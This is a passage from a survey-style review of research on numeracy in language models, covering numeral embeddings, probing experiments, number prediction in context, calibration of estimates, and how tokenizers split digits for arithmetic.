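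Naik and colleagues looked at which words follow numbers of different sizes to see where the embeddings' rough information about size came from. In Wikipedia, "July" and "%" were typical of the numbers from 1 to 10, and "census" and "election" of numbers above 1,000, many of which are probably years. In news articles, "ZIP" was typical of numbers above 10,000. These words distinguish broad classes of numbers, but they give little information about whether 3 is closer to 4 or 5.

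Naik and colleagues also tested whether "3" is closer to "three" than to "four". The embeddings were right 48% to 59% of the time. When the researchers replaced "four" with the most distant number word, such as "billion", scores ranged from 10% to 89%, and only GloVe models did better than chance. A GloVe model also had the lowest score, 10%, meaning that its numerals were usually closer to the distant word than to their own names.

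### A reading test with football scores

Wallace and colleagues began with NAQANet, a model that did better with numbers than they expected. In May 2019 it was the best model on DROP, a reading test with questions about short passages, many of them football reports. NAQANet represented each word with its GloVe vector and the output of a small network that processes its characters. It had no component for magnitudes or for comparing numbers, and its only training signal was the right answers.

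NAQANet had an F1 score of 49 on all questions and 89 on questions such as "Which country is a bigger exporter, Brazil or Uruguay?". The difference exaggerates its skill, because these questions name both possible answers, so a guess would be right about half the time. It scored 50 on comparisons that don't name two options, such as "Which player had a touchdown longer than 20 yards?". Its score of 68 on questions about the longest, shortest or largest item is better evidence of skill, because these questions usually have more than two candidates.

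Wallace and colleagues left out DROP's addition and subtraction questions because NAQANet could answer them without information about the numbers' magnitudes. To find how many years passed between two games, it only has to put a plus sign on "2003" and a minus sign on "1997", and it can choose the signs from the surrounding words.

They then picked a random integer for each passage and either added it to every number or multiplied every number by it. Neither changes the order of the numbers, so the longest field goal is still the longest.

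| Change to the numbers | F1 on longest/shortest questions |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Add 1–20 | 64.1 |
| Add 21–100 | 40.4 |
| Multiply by 2–10 | 39.3 |
| Multiply by 11–100 | 32.0 |

Writing numbers as words had a similar effect. Replacing the numbers up to 20 with words lowered F1 by only 4 points, but replacing those from 21 to 100 lowered it by 22. NAQANet could therefore compare the kinds of numbers that were common in its training data, but it had not learned a general rule. Adding a copy of each comparison question with larger numbers to the training data doubled its score on longest/shortest questions whose numbers were larger still.

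### Three tasks for a probe

NAQANet must have got its information about magnitude from its input vectors, so Wallace and colleagues tested various kinds of vectors separately. They trained probes on three tasks:

- **List maximum:** pick the largest of five numbers. A random guess is right 20% of the time.
- **Decoding:** work out a number's value from its vector.
- **Addition:** work out the sum of two numbers from their vectors.

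The probes were trained on 80% of the integers in a range and tested on the rest, so the tests measured interpolation. The numbers in each list were close together, with a typical spread of about 10 for the range up to 9,999. Results for decoding and addition were reported as root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

Besides word2vec and GloVe, they tested ELMo and BERT, two language models whose vectors depend on context. ELMo takes a word's characters as input, while BERT takes subword tokens. They also tested a character CNN, a network that slides small filters over a numeral's characters, both with its random starting weights and after training it together with the probe. The last column of the table shows how well probes trained on 0–150 extrapolate to 151–160.

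| Vectors | List maximum, 0–9,999 | Decoding RMSE, 0–9,999 | Addition RMSE, 0–9,999 | List maximum, 151–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.21 | 2,883 | 4,389 | 0.17 |
| word2vec | 0.71 | 333 | 210 | 0.14 |
| GloVe | 0.72 | 174 | 180 | 0.19 |
| BERT | 0.52 | 432 | 455 | 0.35 |
| ELMo | 0.76 | 62 | 46 | 0.65 |
| Character CNN, untrained | 0.84 | 44 | 69 | 0.80 |
| Character CNN, trained on the task | 0.88 | 12 | 15 | 0.81 |
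| The number's value | 0.68 | 276 | 654 | not reported |

All the ready-made embeddings did far better than random vectors when the test numbers came from the training range. (Some addition errors are smaller than the decoding errors, although adding two misread numbers should make the result worse. There are far more pairs of numbers than single numbers to train on, so the errors probably depend partly on the amount of training data.)

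### What an untrained network can do

The untrained character CNN outperformed ELMo and BERT at finding the largest of five numbers. Its random filters still respond to digits consistently, so numerals with similar digits get similar vectors, and the probe can learn how much weight to give each digit. ELMo's score of 0.76 is therefore not evidence that training on text taught it magnitudes. BERT scored 0.52, slightly below the 0.55 of an untrained character LSTM. Wallace and colleagues suspect that BERT scored poorly because of how subword tokens split numerals.

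GloVe's lower score is better evidence of learning from text, because GloVe treats "75" as a single symbol and has no access to its digits.

The character CNN was sensitive to how the numerals were aligned, even though it had access to their digits. Software often makes strings equally long by adding padding at the end. With x as padding, 11 and 110 become "11xxx" and "110xx", so the second character is the units digit in one numeral and the tens digit in the other. Padding at the start gives "xxx11" and "xx110", which keeps each place value in the same position. Switching to this padding greatly reduced the error on unseen numbers. Developers face the same alignment issue when they decide how to group digits into tokens.

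A probe given only each number's value did badly on the largest range, although this input should have made the tasks easy. It picked the largest of five numbers 99% of the time for numbers up to 99, but only 68% of the time for numbers up to 9,999. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the raw values were too large or varied too much for training to work well. Using base-10 logarithms instead of the raw values helped, and the table shows these results.

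Logarithms make the inputs smaller, but they also shrink the gaps between large numbers. The logarithms of 5,000 and 5,010 are 3.6990 and 3.6998, and the probe has to tell such numbers apart while handling inputs from 0 to 4. This probably explains part of the poor result, which also clearly shows that a probe can fail even when its input contains all the information it needs.

### Outside the training range

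When Wallace and colleagues trained the probes on numbers up to 150 and tested them on 151–160, word2vec and GloVe fell to chance and BERT to 0.35. The untrained character CNN still scored 0.80. When they widened the test range to 151–200, it fell to 0.41, while the trained one scored 0.73.

In another experiment, decoding probes trained on numbers between −500 and 500 were tested on numbers between −2,000 and 2,000. With word2vec, the predictions fell as the true values rose. With BERT, the predictions mostly stayed near the highest value in the training data.

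A probe trained on GloVe vectors for numbers from the whole range up to 999 found the largest of five unseen numbers 78% of the time, so the failures above 150 do not show that the embeddings lack order there. The probes failed when they had to apply a rule learned on small numbers to larger ones. The cause may be the probe, since neural networks often extrapolate badly, or the embedding, if the direction that separates 20 from 30 does not also separate 151 from 160.

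### Why the verdicts differ

Cosine similarity depends on every entry of a vector, while a probe can learn which entries matter. Suppose the vectors for 3, 4 and 5 were (3, 0), (4, 9) and (5, 0), with the value in the first entry and some other aspect of how people use the numeral in the second. The vector for 3 is much closer to the one for 5 than to the one for 4, so the embedding fails Naik and colleagues' strict tests. A linear probe would give the second entry zero weight and recover all three values correctly.

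The two papers also set different standards of precision. On integers up to 999, a probe on GloVe vectors had an RMSE of 14, which is small compared with the range but far too large to tell 4 from 5. Measures of overall fit, such as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the values that the predictions account for, can be high despite such errors. GloVe's RMSE of 174 on the range up to 9,999 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.996.

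Naik and colleagues' own data support this explanation. When they estimated each number's value from the values of its nearest neighbours, the $R^2$ for the ready-made embeddings was between 0.41 and 0.83. They took this as evidence that the embeddings capture approximate magnitude, and Wallace and colleagues would have done the same.

The results on number words are also compatible. Wallace and colleagues trained separate probes on number words, and the probes using GloVe embeddings found the largest of five words between "zero" and "ninety-nine" 90% of the time. This shows that the embeddings encode the order of number words, but not that "three" is close to "3", which is what Naik and colleagues tested.

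The two papers showed that ordinary embeddings hold some information about magnitude. They did not settle how precise this information is, how large the numbers can be before it breaks down, or whether a model can apply it to numbers outside its training range. Later researchers, including Yuchi and colleagues, studied these questions in the hidden states of large language models.

### Numbers in search

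Text-embedding models turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector. Search systems use them to find the passages whose vectors are most similar to a question's, and many chatbots look things up this way. These systems usually measure similarity by cosine, so Naik and colleagues' strict standard matters in practice here.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 of these models on 1,000 questions about finance. Each question came with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?" should be closer to "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to the same sentence with 5%. Across 18 number formats, the models chose correctly 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

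Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and those based on older, smaller encoders averaged 51%. Accuracy was at chance level for four-digit integers and highest for decimals such as 0.8, where models averaged 62% and the best model reached 74%. A version of the leading open models trained further on financial text did no better than the original. Most models did better when Deng and colleagues removed the financial context and asked questions such as "Which number is above 200?"

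The models were also much better at "above" questions than "below" questions. A model that always preferred the larger number would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, so an overall score near 50% does not mean the number had no effect.

Deng and colleagues also trained a linear probe to read the number from each answer's vector, and concluded that this was easier with the older encoders than with the models built from large language models. Their figures do not support this. They report adjusted $R^2$, which corrects for the number of inputs:

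$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

With $n = 300$ test answers and vectors of $p = 768$ entries, the denominator is negative, so a worse fit gives a higher score. All the reported values are above 1, which should be impossible. Reversing the adjustment gives an $R^2$ of about 0.6 for the encoder RoBERTa and about 0.9 for e5-mistral-7b-instruct, which is built from a large language model. The other encoders range from below zero to 0.8, and the other models built from large language models range from about 0.7 to 0.9. If these recalculated figures are right, many sentence vectors hold a fair estimate of the number, but that information has little effect on cosine similarity.

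Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found similar problems with physical measurements in 24 models. They checked, for example, whether "2 meters" is closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The best model got 75% of such comparisons right, and the average was 68%. Larger or newer models had no clear advantage. In two of the most popular models, 2.5 meters was closer to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity between numerals followed their shared characters or tokens more closely than their values.

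Opitz and Michail also trained a linear probe to weight the entries of the vectors, but this raised the average share of correct comparisons by only 1.5 points. They conclude that the similarity measure is not simply hiding the information. But their probe received only the absolute difference between two vectors in each entry. If magnitude is spread over many entries, a linear probe needs the signs of these differences to combine them, so the vectors may contain more information about magnitude than the probe found.

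Training a search model to handle numbers improves its results. In *NumColBERT*, Fujimaki and Kato (2026) tested a search model that keeps a vector for every token, using queries such as "companies with more than one billion dollars in R&D expenditure". On sentences from news articles, the model's ranking score (out of 1) was 0.30 without special training and 0.50 after ordinary training on such queries. It rose to 0.59 when they gave the numbers in a query more weight and added a training loss that brings queries closer to matching sentences. However, the loss worked just as well when "matching" meant only that the units agreed, so some of the gain may come from telling dollars from percentages rather than from comparing amounts.

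## 2019 to 2023: predicting a missing number from its sentence

The probes of 2019 tested numerals on their own, but whether a number is plausible depends on the sentence around it. For example, 600 pounds is a plausible weight for a tiger but not for a house cat. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups tested whether models' predictions reflect this context, mostly by hiding a number in a sentence and having a model fill it in.

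*Representing Numbers in NLP* (2021), a survey by Thawani, Pujara, Szekely and Ilievski, divides numeracy into seven subtasks according to whether the number is exact or approximate and whether it is abstract or grounded. A grounded number counts or measures something. Filling in a missing number is a grounded task. Some of the tests below require the exact number, and others only its rough size.

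### Orders of magnitude in market news

In *Numeracy-600K*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected 600,000 short Reuters market comments, such as "U.S. Q3 GDP rises 2.9 pct". They hid one numeral in each comment and trained networks to predict which of eight ranges it fell in: below 1, from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, and so on. They did not ask for the exact number because even experienced investors could not choose between 6.9 and 7.

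The best network, which read the comment in both directions, chose the right class 80% of the time. Always choosing the most common class would be right 38% of the time, and a simple model that looked only at which common words appeared in the comment reached 71%. Most of the gain over the 38% baseline therefore came from individual words. The right class also depends partly on writing style, because it is based on the numeral as written. In "wins $425 mln contract", the right class is 100 to 1,000, although the contract is worth $425 million.

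The networks tended to copy the size of a nearby number. In a comment about an analyst cutting a price target "to 8 from" a hidden number, the model chose the class for numbers from 1 to just below 10, but the answer was 10, which falls in the next class. The scoring is also weak because it checks only the class, so it would mark a guess of 9 wrong here and a guess of 99 right.

The networks did poorly on text from sources they were not trained on. A network trained on market comments was right 31% of the time on article titles from a news site, and one trained on titles was right 26% of the time on market comments. Always choosing the class for numbers from 1 to 10 would have done better, with 35% right on the titles and 38% on the comments.

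Chen and colleagues also raised or lowered numerals by various percentages and trained the network to tell whether a numeral was correct, too high or too low. It was right 77% of the time when the change was 90%, but only 58% of the time when the change was 50%. Oddly, it did about as well with changes of 10%, at 59%. This may be because the altered numerals looked unusual. For example, changing 138 by 10% gives 124.2 or 151.8, which adds a decimal.

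### How many legs does a bird have?

*Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents NumerSense, which tests knowledge of exact facts. It has 1,131 sentences such as "A bird usually has two legs" and "A cube has six faces", with the number word hidden. The model ranks 12 candidates ("no" and the words from "zero" to "ten"), and only its first choice counts in the scores below. How close a wrong answer is to the correct number hardly matters in this test, because "three" is as wrong as "four" for the number of legs on a bird.

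| | Original sentences | With altered sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30% | 25% |
| BERT-Large | 38% | 27% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 46% | 36% |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on similar sentences | 54% | 48% |
| People, without looking anything up | 90% | 88% |

The altered sentences have an extra adjective that does not change the correct answer. In one example, BERT correctly predicted that a vehicle has four wheels, but predicted two when "wheels" was changed to "round wheels".

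To find out why models predicted four legs for birds, Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into the sentence "a … usually has [blank] legs". On average, BERT-Large gave "four" a probability of 39% and "two" 18%. It had learned that "four" often comes before "legs", and the name of the animal had too little influence on its answer.

### What a dog weighs

In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) asked whether the vector for "dog" contains what dogs weigh, rather than whether a numeral's vector contains its value. A single number is a poor answer, because dogs vary in weight and many words have several meanings. A "runner", for example, can be a strip of cloth or a person who runs races, so the distribution of lengths that people mention with the word has two peaks.

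They therefore trained linear probes to predict a whole distribution over 12 ranges, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The correct answers came from a database that counts the masses, lengths and prices mentioned with each noun on the web. For models that need a sentence as input, they used templates such as "The dog is heavy". The table shows how often the range with the highest predicted probability was also the most common one in the database.

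| | Length | Mass | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every object | 24% | 15% | 24% |
| word2vec | 30% | 26% | 26% |
| BERT | 42% | 33% | 33% |
| ELMo | 43% | 36% | 37% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best models cover about half the distance between the baseline and an upper bound of 48% to 57%, which is the score of a model that draws a range at random from the true distribution. But a probe that predicted the true distribution perfectly would score 100%, because its most probable range would always be the right one. Measured against 100%, the best models cover at most a quarter of the distance, although the database is too noisy for any model to reach 100%.

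They also trained probes to predict one value, the logarithm of the median. These probes were more accurate than the baseline for mass, at 20% to 22%, but not for length or price. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the median of a distribution with two peaks can lie outside the most common range.

They also trained a version of BERT on text with every number in scientific notation, so that 314.1 became the digits 3141, a marker and the exponent 2. This model was slightly less accurate than BERT in the test above, but its distributions were closer to the true ones on a measure that accounted for the distance between ranges. It also did better on two other datasets. For example, it correctly answered 76% of questions such as whether a person is heavier than a fox, compared with 71% for BERT.

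### A probability for every value

In *An Empirical Investigation of Contextualized Number Prediction*, Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2020) let the model read the text on both sides of the missing number, as Chen and colleagues had. They also wanted a distribution over actual values, as Spithourakis and Riedel had.

They used 24,000 scientific papers and about 306,000 financial news articles. They also used a subset of the news articles in which the model predicted only dollar amounts. Before training, they converted all numbers to values, so that "thirty million" and "30,000,000" became the same, and kept only values between 1 and 10^16. The model also received the order of magnitude of the other numbers in the sentence.

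They scored each best guess $\hat y$ against the true number $y$ in two ways. The log error (log-MAE) is the average distance between the two on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{log-MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left|\log_{10} y_i - \log_{10}\hat y_i\right|$$

A log error of 1 means that guesses are typically off by a factor of 10, and a log error of 0.5 means they are off by a factor of about 3. Unlike the percentage errors used in 2018, log error is the same for a guess ten times too high as for one ten times too low. Exponent accuracy is the share of guesses with the right order of magnitude, that is, with $\lfloor\log_{10} y\rfloor = \lfloor\log_{10}\hat y\rfloor$.

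In a second task, anomaly detection, the model had to give the true number a higher score than a wrong one. The wrong number was either a random number from the training data or the true number with a typing error: an added digit, a missing digit, or the first two digits swapped.

They compared four kinds of output:

- **Log-Laplace:** the network predicts the centre of a distribution with one sharp peak over the logarithm of the number. The width is fixed.
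- **Flow:** the network also predicts three parameters that reshape the logarithm, replacing $\ln y$ with $a + b\ln(cy)$. Multiplying this out shows that $a$ and $c$ only move the peak, which the network could already do, so the real gain is that $b$ lets it change the width.
- **Latent exponent:** the network first chooses the order of magnitude as a class, and then predicts the leading digits as a continuous value.
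- **Mixture of Gaussians:** the output from 2018, with bell curves fitted in advance and weights computed by the network.

### Working through the latent-exponent model

Any number can be written as $m \times 10^k$ with $m$ between 0.1 and 1, so 3.2 million is 0.32 × 10^7. The network gives each exponent $k$ a probability $\pi_k$. For each exponent, it also predicts a value $\mu_k$ for the leading digits, which is the centre of a bell curve with a variance of 0.05. The loss for a number with exponent $k$ and leading digits $m$ is

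$$L = -\ln \pi_k + 10\,(m-\mu_k)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second grows with numerical distance.

Take the sentence "The company sold [blank] last year", where the number could be a count of products or an amount of money. Suppose that the network predicts the following:

| Range | Probability $\pi_k$ | Leading digits $\mu_k$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
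| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.07 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.45 | 0.3 | 3,000,000 |

The network's best guess is 3 million. If the true number is 3.2 million, the loss (without the constant) is 0.799 + 10 × 0.02² = 0.80. If the true number is 6,000, the guess is 500 times too high, but the loss rises only to 0.916 + 10 × 0.1² = 1.02, because the network assigned nearly as much probability to a number in the thousands as to one in the millions.

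A log-Laplace output can't represent these two peaks. Training minimises the average distance on the logarithmic scale, which puts the centre of the distribution at the median. If we treat each range as the single value in the last column, the median is 300,000. The model would then give the highest probability to the least likely range in the table, and a typing error that turned 3 million into 300,000 would look normal.

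A guess of 300,000 has the right order of magnitude 7% of the time, compared with 45% for 3 million. But its average log error is slightly better, at 1.22 compared with 1.32, because it is never extremely far off.

### Which output won

The table gives results on financial news with BERT as the network that reads the sentence. The last two columns show how often a true number scores higher than a wrong one when both are picked at random from the test set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

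| | Log error | Exponent accuracy | Random numbers | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Laplace | 0.57 | 65% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Flow | 0.57 | 66% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Latent exponent | 0.50 | 75% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 1.18 | 21% | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The latent exponent model did best on every measure, and also outperformed a classifier trained to recognise random numbers. Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick attribute this to its ability to produce several peaks. The mixture of Gaussians can also produce several peaks, but its exponent accuracy was below the 24% from always guessing the most common number in the training data. They suspect it failed because they had fitted its curves without any information about the sentences, and they also found it unstable to train.

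The results on scientific papers show the trade-off from the example. The latent exponent had the best exponent accuracy, at 81% compared with 78% for the log-Laplace, but a slightly worse log error, at 0.385 compared with 0.374.

Part of the lead in anomaly detection may come from the way the scores were calculated. The density of the log-Laplace output over $y$ is

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{2y}\,e^{-|\ln y-\mu|}$$

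For every $y$ below the centre $e^\mu$, this simplifies to the constant $\tfrac12 e^{-\mu}$. A number with a missing digit can therefore get the same score as the true one. The published formula for the latent exponent leaves out the corresponding factor, $1/10^k$, so its scores don't favour small numbers in this way. If the code follows the formulas, the comparison is somewhat biased against the log-Laplace.

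Without the other numbers in the sentence, the latent-exponent model's accuracy fell from 75% to 67%. Dollar amounts were harder to predict than financial numbers in general, which include many dates. On dollar amounts, the model had an accuracy of 57% and a log error of 0.91, which means its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 8.

### One token for each power of ten

The latent-exponent model requires a special output layer. In *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023), Thawani and colleagues tested whether a change to the vocabulary would do. They gave BERT one new token for each power of ten, such as "100 to 1,000", and trained it to choose among them like any other tokens. When they needed a single value, they used the geometric mean of the range, which is about 316 for this token. (They also tried the leading digit 5, which gave 500.)

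| | Financial news | Dollar amounts | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exponent accuracy** | | | |
| Ordinary subword tokens | 64% | 29% | 68% |
| One token per power of ten | 74% | 57% | 81% |
| Latent exponent | 75% | 58% | 81% |
| **Log error** | | | |
| Ordinary subword tokens | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| One token per power of ten | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Latent exponent | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

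The new tokens matched the latent exponent in exponent accuracy. This is expected, because that measure ignores the leading digits, which are all the new tokens leave out. On log error, the more informative comparison, the new tokens achieved most of the improvement on dollar amounts and scientific papers, but less than half of it on financial news.

Thawani and colleagues attribute the good results to the distribution of leading digits. Under Benford's law, numbers are spread evenly within each power of ten on a logarithmic scale, which is why so many begin with 1. The geometric mean is the middle of that scale, so a model that chooses the right range and guesses the geometric mean has an average log error of only 0.25, compared with 0.29 if it guesses a leading digit of 5. A network that predicts the leading digits can improve on this only if the sentence contains information about them.

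They also note that leading digits in financial news peak near 2, because the articles contain many years since 2000. This should favour the latent exponent, which can learn to predict about 2,000 for a year. The fixed value of 3,162 has a log error of 0.20 for 2016. That may be why the gap in log error is 0.10 on financial news and only 0.03 on dollar amounts.

Writing numbers in scientific notation or as separate digits did not help consistently, and on financial news both did worse than ordinary subwords. The ranking was similar on facts needed for estimation puzzles, such as the volume of a tennis ball. When trained on financial news, the model with new tokens and the model with a latent exponent each got the order of magnitude right 32% of the time, compared with 26% for subwords.

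A model using the new tokens can't write 799 or 800, only "100 to 1,000". The tokens are more practical for reading numbers, because the original numeral can stay in the text. *Numeracy enhances the Literacy of Language Models* (Thawani, Pujara and Ilievski, 2021) compared six ways of feeding numbers to BERT. Vectors for orders of magnitude worked best, improving its predictions of missing words by more than two percentage points.

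### Asking current models for a distribution

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models behind chatbots are far larger than the standard BERT model, which has 110 million parameters, and they write numbers with ordinary tokens. Users can ask a chatbot for an estimate and for how uncertain it is, but it is harder to know whether to trust the answer.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate 178 averages from datasets on salaries, company finance and health. One example is the average funding of non-tech companies outside the US with more than ten employees. The researchers chose most of the conditions that defined these groups at random, so the answers were unlikely to appear in the training data. The models had to give each estimate as a probability distribution, such as a bell curve with a stated mean and standard deviation.

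For comparison, they estimated each average from a few random records of the same group. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the true average than these estimates did.

| | 5 records | 10 records | 20 records | 30 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Health | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |

The model's knowledge was thus worth fewer than five salary records and between ten and twenty health records. The finance results barely changed with the number of records, probably because a few very large companies make small samples unreliable. Combining the model's distribution with the records usually gave a better estimate than the records alone, but with 30 health records it did so only 50% of the time.

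Renda and colleagues scored whole distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises a distribution for being far from the truth and for being too wide. o4-mini's score was 2.4 times as bad as that of a distribution estimated from five records for salaries, 1.2 times as bad for health, and about equal for company finance. All the models tended to overestimate. Their stated uncertainty predicted their errors well in the health data, but not reliably in the salary or company finance data. Changing the prompt or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

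Models' stated ranges are often much too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small commercial models for the order of magnitude of quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. Ranges meant to contain the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 99% ranges were no more reliable (64%) than its 90% ranges (63%).

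Ranges calculated from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to its possible answers did better, at 90% and 85%. Its predictive distribution therefore seems to reflect its uncertainty better than the ranges it writes. But at the 90% level, the calculated ranges scored worse than the written ones on a measure that also penalises width. Other researchers have since read such predictive distributions from hidden states.

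Newer models have not solved this problem. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly various features affect an outcome, such as how a house's features affect its price. They then used the models' estimates as the starting point for a statistical analysis of 20 examples. This clearly improved predictions on one of four main datasets and made them worse on another. The ranges the models gave contained between 10% and 100% of the true values, depending on the test. Zou and Liu also cite a 2026 study by Hobor and colleagues, in which eleven models gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time but did so only 9% to 44% of the time.

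The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, because the errors were nearly the same each time. When Zou and Liu replaced the features' names with "feature 1", "feature 2" and so on, Claude always gave a default mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.

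## 2021 to 2026: digits, groups of digits, or one token for each number

A chatbot writes numbers in ordinary tokens, and the developers of its tokenizer decide how many digits each token can hold. Their choice affects how easily the model learns arithmetic. Since 2021, researchers have compared ways of splitting numerals, and some have tried giving each number a single token instead.

### Four ways to split 1234567

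| | 1234567 | 12345678 |
|---|---|---|
| Subwords (one possible result) | 12 · 345 · 67 | 123 · 45 · 678 |
| Single digits | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 · 8 |
| Threes from the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | 123 · 456 · 78 |
| Threes from the right | 1 · 234 · 567 | 12 · 345 · 678 |

Subword splits follow no rule that a model could learn. Grouping digits in threes from the left is regular, but the value of a token depends on how many digits follow it. The token "123" at the start of a seven-digit numeral stands for 1,230,000, but at the start of an eight-digit numeral it stands for 12,300,000. Grouping in threes from the right splits numerals where people put commas, so the last token is always the number of ones, the one before it the number of thousands, and the one before that the number of millions.

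This matters for addition, which combines digits with the same place value. Take 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. With threes from the right, the tokens line up:

| | From the right | From the left |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 8 · 302 · 080 | 830 · 208 · 0 |
| Second number | 3 · 529 · 456 | 352 · 945 · 6 |
| Sum | 11 · 831 · 536 | 118 · 315 · 36 |

When digits are grouped in threes from the right, each token of the sum comes from the two tokens above it, apart from any carry. Grouping from the left misaligns the tokens here because the sum has one more digit than the numbers being added. Apart from carries, the 3 in "315" comes from the last digits of 830 and 352, and the 15 comes from the first two digits of 208 and 945. Padding numerals at the end caused a similar misalignment in Wallace and colleagues' character network.

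### Learning to add from 1,000 examples

In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) showed how much the written form of a number can matter. They trained a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a pretrained language model, on 1,000 additions in each run, varying only how they wrote the numbers.

| Format | How it writes 832 | Accuracy on addition |
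|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subwords | 832 | zero from 5 digits |
| Separate digits | 8 3 2 | falls to zero at 15 digits |
| Separate digits, padded to equal length | 0 8 3 2 | about 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits |
| Digits with position markers | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |

T5's tokenizer might split 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2", so the model has to learn from very few examples that a token sometimes means one digit and sometimes two. Splitting numbers into single digits removes this difficulty, but the model still has to count how many digits follow a digit to find its place value, and counting gets harder as numbers get longer. The position markers give the place value directly, and with them the model learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits.

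With enough training data, models reached at least 97% accuracy with every format, so the format mostly affects how much data a model needs. Whatever the format, even models with 3 billion parameters failed on numbers longer than those in their training data.

### Threes from the left in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numerals into groups of three digits, starting from the left. To test whether this harms their arithmetic, Singh and Strouse had the models add numbers of seven to nine digits after showing them eight worked examples. The researchers could not choose the tokens directly, so they wrote the numbers with commas, which forces the tokenizer to group digits from the right. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

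Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, so the gain does not seem to depend on commas being a familiar way to write large numbers. The added tokens give the model more steps of computation, but that probably does not explain the gain either. When Singh and Strouse added separators but kept the digits grouped from the left, accuracy did not recover and often fell.

GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both groupings when the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When the sum was longer than both numbers, its accuracy with digits grouped in threes from the left was only 8.25%. In nearly all of these errors, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries in a problem made no clear difference.

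A possible reason is that the digit falls in a different token from the digits it depends on. When two numbers of equal length have a sum that is one digit longer, the fourth digit of the sum starts its second token but comes from the last digits of the two numbers' first tokens. In the example above, the 3 in "315" is such a digit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the seventh digit likewise starts the third token and comes from the last digits of the second tokens, yet it was wrong only some of the time.

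GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the worked examples repeated the problem with commas before giving the answer, its accuracy was nearly as high as when the problem had commas from the start. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less, so the model also needed the problem in that form.

Newer models still have this problem. Meta's Llama 3.1 splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter version with the input digits grouped from the right instead, without retraining it. Its accuracy on additions and subtractions of 10-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

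### What current models use

The table combines classifications by several research groups, who mostly inspected the vocabularies of published tokenizers. Tokens in the last column usually hold up to three digits.

| Developer | One token per digit | Multi-digit tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, gpt-oss |
| Google | PaLM, Gemma 1 to 3, Gemini 2.5 | |
| Meta | Llama 1 and 2 | Llama 3 and 4 |
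| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-Coder, DeepSeek-Math | DeepSeek-R1 and V3.1 |
| Microsoft | Phi-3 | Phi-4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen to Qwen 2.5 | |
| Mistral | Mistral | |
| Moonshot | | Kimi K2 |

Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft all switched from single-digit to multi-digit tokens. Singh and Strouse suspect that developers choose larger tokens because they shorten the text, so a model sees more data for the same number of training tokens. Kreitner and colleagues list Qwen3 among the models with multi-digit tokens, but *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists it among those with single-digit tokens. The classifications stop at models from 2025, and many developers of proprietary models do not document their tokenizers.

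Singh and Strouse found it too expensive to train the same model at full scale with different tokenizations, and wanted someone else to do it. Kreitner and colleagues later did this with models of 117 million parameters. When they trained each model only on multiplication, the model with single-digit tokens got about 96% of the significant digits right before its first error, compared with 56% for the model with tokens of up to three digits. Both used the same number of training tokens, but single-digit tokenization uses more tokens per problem, so that model trained on about a third fewer problems.

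### What a model must compute for one token

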